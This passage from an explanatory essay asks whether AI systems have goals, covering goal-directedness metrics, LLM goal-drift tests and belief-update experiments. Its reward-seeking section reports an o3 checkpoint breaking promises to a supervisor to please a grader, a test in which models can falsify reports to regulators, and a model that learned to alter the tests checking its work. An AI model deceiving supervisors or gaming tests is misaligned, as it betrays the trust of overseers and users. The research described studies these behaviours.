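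To make the first prediction, they consider agents of every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level they assume that the agent is as random as it can be while still doing that well, so that the prediction uses no information except the goal. For a single choice among *n* moves, such an agent takes a move with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The utility is how much the move serves the goal, and β stands for competence. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

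score = max over β of the average of [ln *p*(move taken) − ln(1/*n*)]

Suppose a robot in a grid can move up, down, left or right. It moves towards its charger 95 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 5 per cent evenly among the other three moves, which are equally useless for getting there. The best prediction then matches how often the robot actually makes each move.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
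|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the goal | 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.0167 | −0.25 |
| Prediction from chance | ln 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Score | −0.25 − (−1.39) | 1.13 |

The figures are in nats, a unit of information, and those in the table are rounded. A robot that never made a wrong move would score 1.39, and one that moved at random would score 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has only two moves and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. Scores from successive choices add up, so a long run of good moves scores higher than a single one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as an amount of evidence that the behaviour is not random.

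Reading it as anything more gives implausible results. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal of getting cheese predicts its behaviour just as well if β is negative. A marble released from any of the four sides of a bowl heads for the centre every time, so if we count its direction as a choice among four moves, it gets the maximum score of 1.39.

The score also depends on what the researchers decide to measure. Any system that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly directed at performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. The score cannot distinguish between goals that are always achieved together. When the coin is at the end of every level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the CoinRun network's moves equally well.

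Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add the case of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0, the same as if it were wandering about. The search for the nonexistent planet Vulcan raised the same problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal.

### How hard language models work at a given goal

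A clumsy mouse that tries hard may get a lower score than a skilful one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

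Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and a model is able to build one of 18 centimetres but builds one of 17. Its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The researchers split larger tasks into parts and tested each model on the parts separately to find out what it could do. The models worked with up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the height. One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.

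Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They estimated a block's height well when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score and may not have fallen short at all. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

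All eight models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it distinguishes being unable to do a task from not bothering to do it. But "not bothering" is a guess about the cause. A model could also take too few measurements because nothing in the larger task prompted it to take more, much as people cooking four dishes forget to check the oven.

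A related test is whether a model sticks to its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a goal and then put them under pressure to pursue competing ones. In the hardest setting, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text. But every model drifted to some degree.

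In both studies, the researchers set the goal. A perfect score would mean that a model served that goal as well as it could, as a good tool should. To find a goal that belongs to the model, researchers would have to look for something it pursues without being asked.

### Changing what a model believes

Suppose one student wants to understand history and another wants good marks. If the teacher marks well, both read the same books and write equally careful essays, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Now suppose both come to believe that the teacher counts only pages. The student who wants marks will start writing longer essays, and the other has no reason to.

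This works because people's actions depend on their beliefs and desires together. A single action fits many combinations of the two, just as a cat's crouching at a mousehole fits several goals. If changing only the belief about how to reach a certain goal makes the behaviour change to match, that is evidence that the goal was guiding the behaviour. A fixed habit would not change, and neither would the marble's behaviour, because the marble has no beliefs to alter.

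Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this idea to test whether models have the unwanted goal of doing whatever a grader rewards. A grader is an automatic process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model with this goal behaves like one that has learned to do what its users and developers want.

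The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader prefers. They did this instead of putting the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. The documents never described how AI models behave, so that the model could not merely imitate a description.

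An early version of the experiment had a flaw. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain programming style might use that style because it concluded that users like it too. So the researchers gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants loops and users want list comprehensions, which are more compact, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies use the style their grader prefers, they can't both be trying to please users.

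The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then gets a programming task it can complete only by breaking that promise. In the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the proportion of runs in which the model broke its promise.

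| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9 per cent. It mostly kept its word when the grader rewarded that and mostly broke it otherwise. The wishes of the company's leadership made much less difference. It often stated this choice outright in its written reasoning. A second test, in which a model can falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

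The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to alter the tests that checked its work. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

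This is better evidence of a learned goal than the CoinRun network provides. That network kept running right when doing so no longer earned reward, whereas the late version of o3 used honesty and deception as means, switching between them according to which it had learned would be rewarded. Neither its developers nor its users had asked it to put the grader first.

The finding about o3 is limited because it comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as a property that a model has only in certain kinds of situation. The test cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The student example has the same gap, because a student may want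 good marks only to get a job.

The argument also assumes that a model has something like beliefs to change. Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer some support for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer a hidden belief from a model's outputs and check how well it predicts the model's other outputs. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that these predictions generally work better for more capable models. Under Dennett's intentional stance, that is enough to attribute beliefs to a model, though critics of this view will want more than useful predictions.

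### Whether there is a fact about the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such experiments can reveal what a system's goal really is. They argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a measurement shows only how well the system fits the framework used to describe it. Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will end its hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content with it tomorrow. One can always add another condition, and the mouse's behaviour will fit many of the resulting descriptions equally well.

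They also think the usual models fail when agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees a second mouse turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second mouse can't smell the cheese or is bluffing, and the second mouse may be reasoning about the first in the same way. Calculating what each should do soon becomes impractical.

They argue that looking inside a system does not help identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it knows only that it wants something yellow.

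Their point about detail is sound, but it applies to people as well. The woman at her desk wants water, and there may be no answer to whether she would accept sparkling water from a cup. That would make her goal vague in its details, but it would not make it a product of somebody's framework. The CoinRun experiments also left some questions about the network's goal open, but they ruled out the coin and the wall. The network would have run through the wall however anyone defined a goal. An observer's choices affect whether to call the network's tendency a goal much more than they affect which tendency it has.

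The experiment with 1,000 networks is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because it tested only whether the same task leaves the same mark on the weights of many separate networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead studies the activity of a single system, a language model, as it moves through a grid towards a target. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned in writing before moving, its internal activity came to carry less information about positions and more about its next action.

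This resembles the stored pattern that engineers could add to the torpedo, except that nobody added this one. A map that researchers can decode might not affect behaviour, so the next step is to alter the inner state and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with its model Claude Fable 5. Researchers found activity in the network that represents the grader, and when they suppressed it during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

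Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that goal-seeking doesn't always need a stored goal. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, without representing the goal. If they are right, failing to find a stored goal doesn't show that a system has no goal. But finding a stored goal that controls behaviour is still good evidence that the system has a goal, and that evidence doesn't depend on how anyone describes the system.

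### A Valentine's party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. They mean language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with such agents in 2023. Each agent began with a written backstory. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plans.

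On a widely held view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition and also passes Dennett's test, since it would be hard to explain what the planner's many conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that on some theories, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, so the planner wants nothing if software feels nothing. They reply that most theories of desire do not require feeling, and that a person could act from duty without any pleasure.

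Their argument is persuasive if those theories are right about people, but philosophers developed the theories for creatures whose desires nobody had specified in writing. The planner wanted a party because a researcher had written a sentence saying that she did, and a different sentence would have made her want to run for mayor. Many people will conclude that the purpose is the researcher's. People can also acquire a desire from a single sentence, as when a friend mentions that a film is good, but they usually have other desires that the suggestion has to fit, whereas the planner had little beyond her backstory.

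Another objection is that a language model only plays characters. The same model generated the thoughts of every resident of Smallville, including residents with different aims, and it would have played a villain as readily as a host. On this view, the party planner is only a role, and the model has no stable aim of its own, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland.

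Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept most of this, because they attribute the desire to the language agent, which includes the files as well as the model. The comparison with an actor is also imperfect, because a language agent with access to a bank account could spend real money on a party, while Macbeth's ambition has no effect outside the play. An actor also has desires of his own, such as wanting to be paid, that explain why he takes the part. If a model has no such desires, the character's aims may be the only ones there are.

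Experiments can partly answer whether a model has anything behind the characters it plays. The late version of o3 favoured the grader across many programming tasks, although its instructions did not tell it to. That looks like an aim it brought to its roles, as an actor might play every role to please the critics. But one could also describe it as another role, that of a model taking a test, which training had made it quick to adopt.

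Models also seem to have stable tendencies when they choose their own goals, though these differ from people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and five models chose what to work on in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. This counts against the idea that a model has no character until someone assigns it one, but it doesn't show that the models wanted anything, because behaviour can be consistent without a desire behind it.

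Fluent conversation is weak evidence that a language model has purposes. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding that it plainly lacked. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that people perceive minds in language much as they see faces in clouds. They accept that current systems can be described "as if" they had goals, but treat any stronger claim as a separate question for each capacity. A model that writes "I want to help" was probably trained on that sentence or many like it, but imitation less easily explains what the model does when its beliefs change.

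Those who think that only self-maintaining things have purposes of their own will deny that these systems have any, because nothing in a trained network depends on the coin, the party or the grader's approval. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a tendency to please the grader remains whether it succeeds or fails. During training, however, the tendency survives because it pleases the grader, and training would weaken it if it stopped doing so. In this respect it resembles the self-maintaining habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe.
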